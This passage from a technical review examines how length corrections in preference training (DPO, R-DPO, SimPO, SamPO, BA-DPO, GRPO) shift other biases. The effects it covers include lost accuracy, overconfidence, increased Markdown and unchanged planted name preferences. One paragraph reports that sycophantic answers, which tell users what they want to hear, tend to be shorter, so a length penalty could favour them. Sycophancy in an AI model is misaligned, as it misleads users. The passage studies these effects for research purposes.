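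The test may also have favoured short answers. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and the average was 250 for DPO and 246 for R-DPO, so most of these answers must have ended at or near the limit. Many probably stopped mid-sentence. If the supervised model's answers were just as long, a judge could reasonably prefer a complete one-word reply, but the paper doesn't report their length. It also gives R-DPO and an unrelated method the same average, 246.28 tokens, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

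On TL;DR, where a summary has to cover a post's main points, extremely short summaries failed. In one example, the preferred summary explains that someone the writer met online is about to move away and gives both people's ages. SimPO's summary has no subject and reduces these details to "Age gap and distance issues."

These results may not be typical of SimPO, because the researchers trained this model with the same learning rate and target margin as when mathematics accuracy fell on Tulu 2.

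Shorter answers can also keep the errors of longer ones. Lu and colleagues print two answers to a question about when the Japanese battleship Yamato was built. The DPO model first denies that a ship of that name existed, then describes it. The SamPO model answers more directly, but it dates the launch to December 1941 instead of August 1940 and wrongly implies that the American Iowa-class battleships were larger. Both models date the ship's commissioning to 1942, a year too late.

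### When reducing one bias increases another

A length correction can also change features that nobody intended to change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) uses its title for cases in which correcting one bias strengthens another and the answers get no better. The researchers demonstrated this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with the reward

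$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

where R_RM is a reward model's score and λ is the charge per 100 tokens. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

As λ rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one dropped from 72% to 65%. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test did not change, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed these problems.

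The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because expressions of doubt take up words. A simplified model in the paper shows how such side effects arise. It assumes that the features of the reference model's answers follow a joint normal distribution and that the reward is linear in them. If a feature f has correlation ρ_f with length, its average then changes by

$$\frac{\text{change in } f}{\text{standard deviation of } f}=\rho_f\cdot\frac{\text{change in length}}{\text{standard deviation of length}}$$

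If hedging has a correlation of 0.4 with length, shortening answers by half a standard deviation reduces hedging by 0.2 standard deviations. This calculation doesn't depend on how much the reward favours confidence, so confidence can rise simply because the reference model's shorter answers are more confident, without any "pressure" moving from one rewarded feature to another.

The formula also holds for R-DPO's ideal solution, which is the same as that of reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty per token. But R-DPO learns from existing pairs and may not reach it. The GRPO experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about preference losses, and the paper does not train any models with DPO.

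The researchers also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot always show whether a correction succeeded or did harm. They construct four reference models for which the same correction has different effects, even though every score on the fixed set is identical. Detecting the difference requires sampling answers from the models trained with and without the correction, then comparing their quality and other features. *BA-DPO* measures its held-out gap on a fixed set of pairs, so the gap alone cannot show whether a bias has moved to another feature.

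The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all of this evidence. They classify SimPO and SamPO as undetermined and R-DPO as a failure in one setting, TL;DR with β = 0.05. They estimate that the length penalty lowered the win rate in that setting from about 56% to 45%. With 256 prompts per model, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors, although Park and colleagues described it as not significant. This comparison is also the most unfavourable of several, each from a single training run, and the judge may have preferred longer summaries.

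Correcting for length can improve accuracy in some setups. Another method in the review estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts that trend before using the scores to label DPO pairs. It raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points over DPO with uncorrected scores, and the models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost on eight benchmarks under ordinary DPO.

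The review then tested the same correction by using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction. With one reward model, the selected answers were 3.6 points less accurate on GSM8K. The correlation within a prompt is the relevant one for DPO, because each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

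Length can also be linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

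### Markdown and other biases in BA-DPO

*BA-DPO* provides a more direct test for preference losses. The MultiPref annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, by 0.98 in log-odds. The researchers measured how many answers from the R-DPO and SamPO models in their length experiment contained Markdown. They adjusted this rate for answer length, so that shorter answers alone could not lower it. They also trained BA-DPO again with Markdown as the bias to correct.

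| Model size | Method | Markdown rate | Held-out gap for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Reference model | 58.3% | – |
| | DPO | 61.8% ± 5.3 | 0.066 |
| | R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 63.4% ± 0.3 | −0.039 |
| | SamPO | 63.6% ± 4.9 | 0.053 |
| | BA-DPO | 59.2% ± 2.7 | 0.004 |
| 8 billion | Reference model | 56.0% | – |
| | DPO | 56.7% ± 3.4 | 0.067 |
| | R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 56.8% ± 4.1 | −0.031 |
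| | SamPO | 56.9% ± 1.3 | 0.040 |
| | BA-DPO | 53.6% ± 1.8 | 0.033 |

Unlike its effect on length, DPO's effect on the Markdown rate was too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. This may be because exactly one response used Markdown in only 26% of votes, whereas the two responses differed greatly in length in 59%. DPO's implicit reward predicted votes better when only one response used Markdown, so DPO still learned some preference for it.

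R-DPO reversed this gap but did not reduce the Markdown in the model's answers. Its higher Markdown rate at 0.5 billion parameters is weak evidence that it replaced a length bias with a formatting bias. The narrow interval covers only differences between training seeds, and with 300 test prompts, the reference model's Markdown rate has a standard error of almost three percentage points.

Raising α to 0.02, four times the value in the table, had a much larger effect. R-DPO's answers fell to 138 tokens, 157 fewer than the reference model's. The judge scored them at −1.49, below the reference model's −1.15, so preference training had made the model worse by this measure.

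On held-out pairs with a large difference in length, the collapsed model's implicit reward agreed with only 28.7% of votes. The longer response won 73% of these votes, so a model that always chose the shorter one would agree with 27%. If the collapsed model's choices were unrelated to the votes apart from the effect of length, it favoured the shorter response in about 96% of pairs, not the two in three that the paper concludes.

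The Markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO in the same series of runs. The researchers interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting. The result is consistent with this, but it comes from one training run of the smaller model. The adjustment for length also makes the estimate less reliable, because it gives extra weight to the few long answers that the collapsed model still wrote.

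The experiment with planted preferences for certain names shows no such shift. DPO gave names associated with women a probability of 96.4%, and R-DPO with α = 0.005 gave them 96.7%. The probability had little room to rise, so this does not rule out substitution, but the length penalty clearly left the existing bias in place. It also moved the model further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.054 per token compared with 0.038 for DPO.

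BA-DPO has a similar limitation when developers declare only some of the biases in the data. The planted annotators also favoured names associated with Black people. When the researchers declared both preferences, BA-DPO removed 89% of the gender-related shift and 81% of the race-related one. When they declared only the gender preference, it removed 28% of the gender-related shift and 1% of the race-related one.
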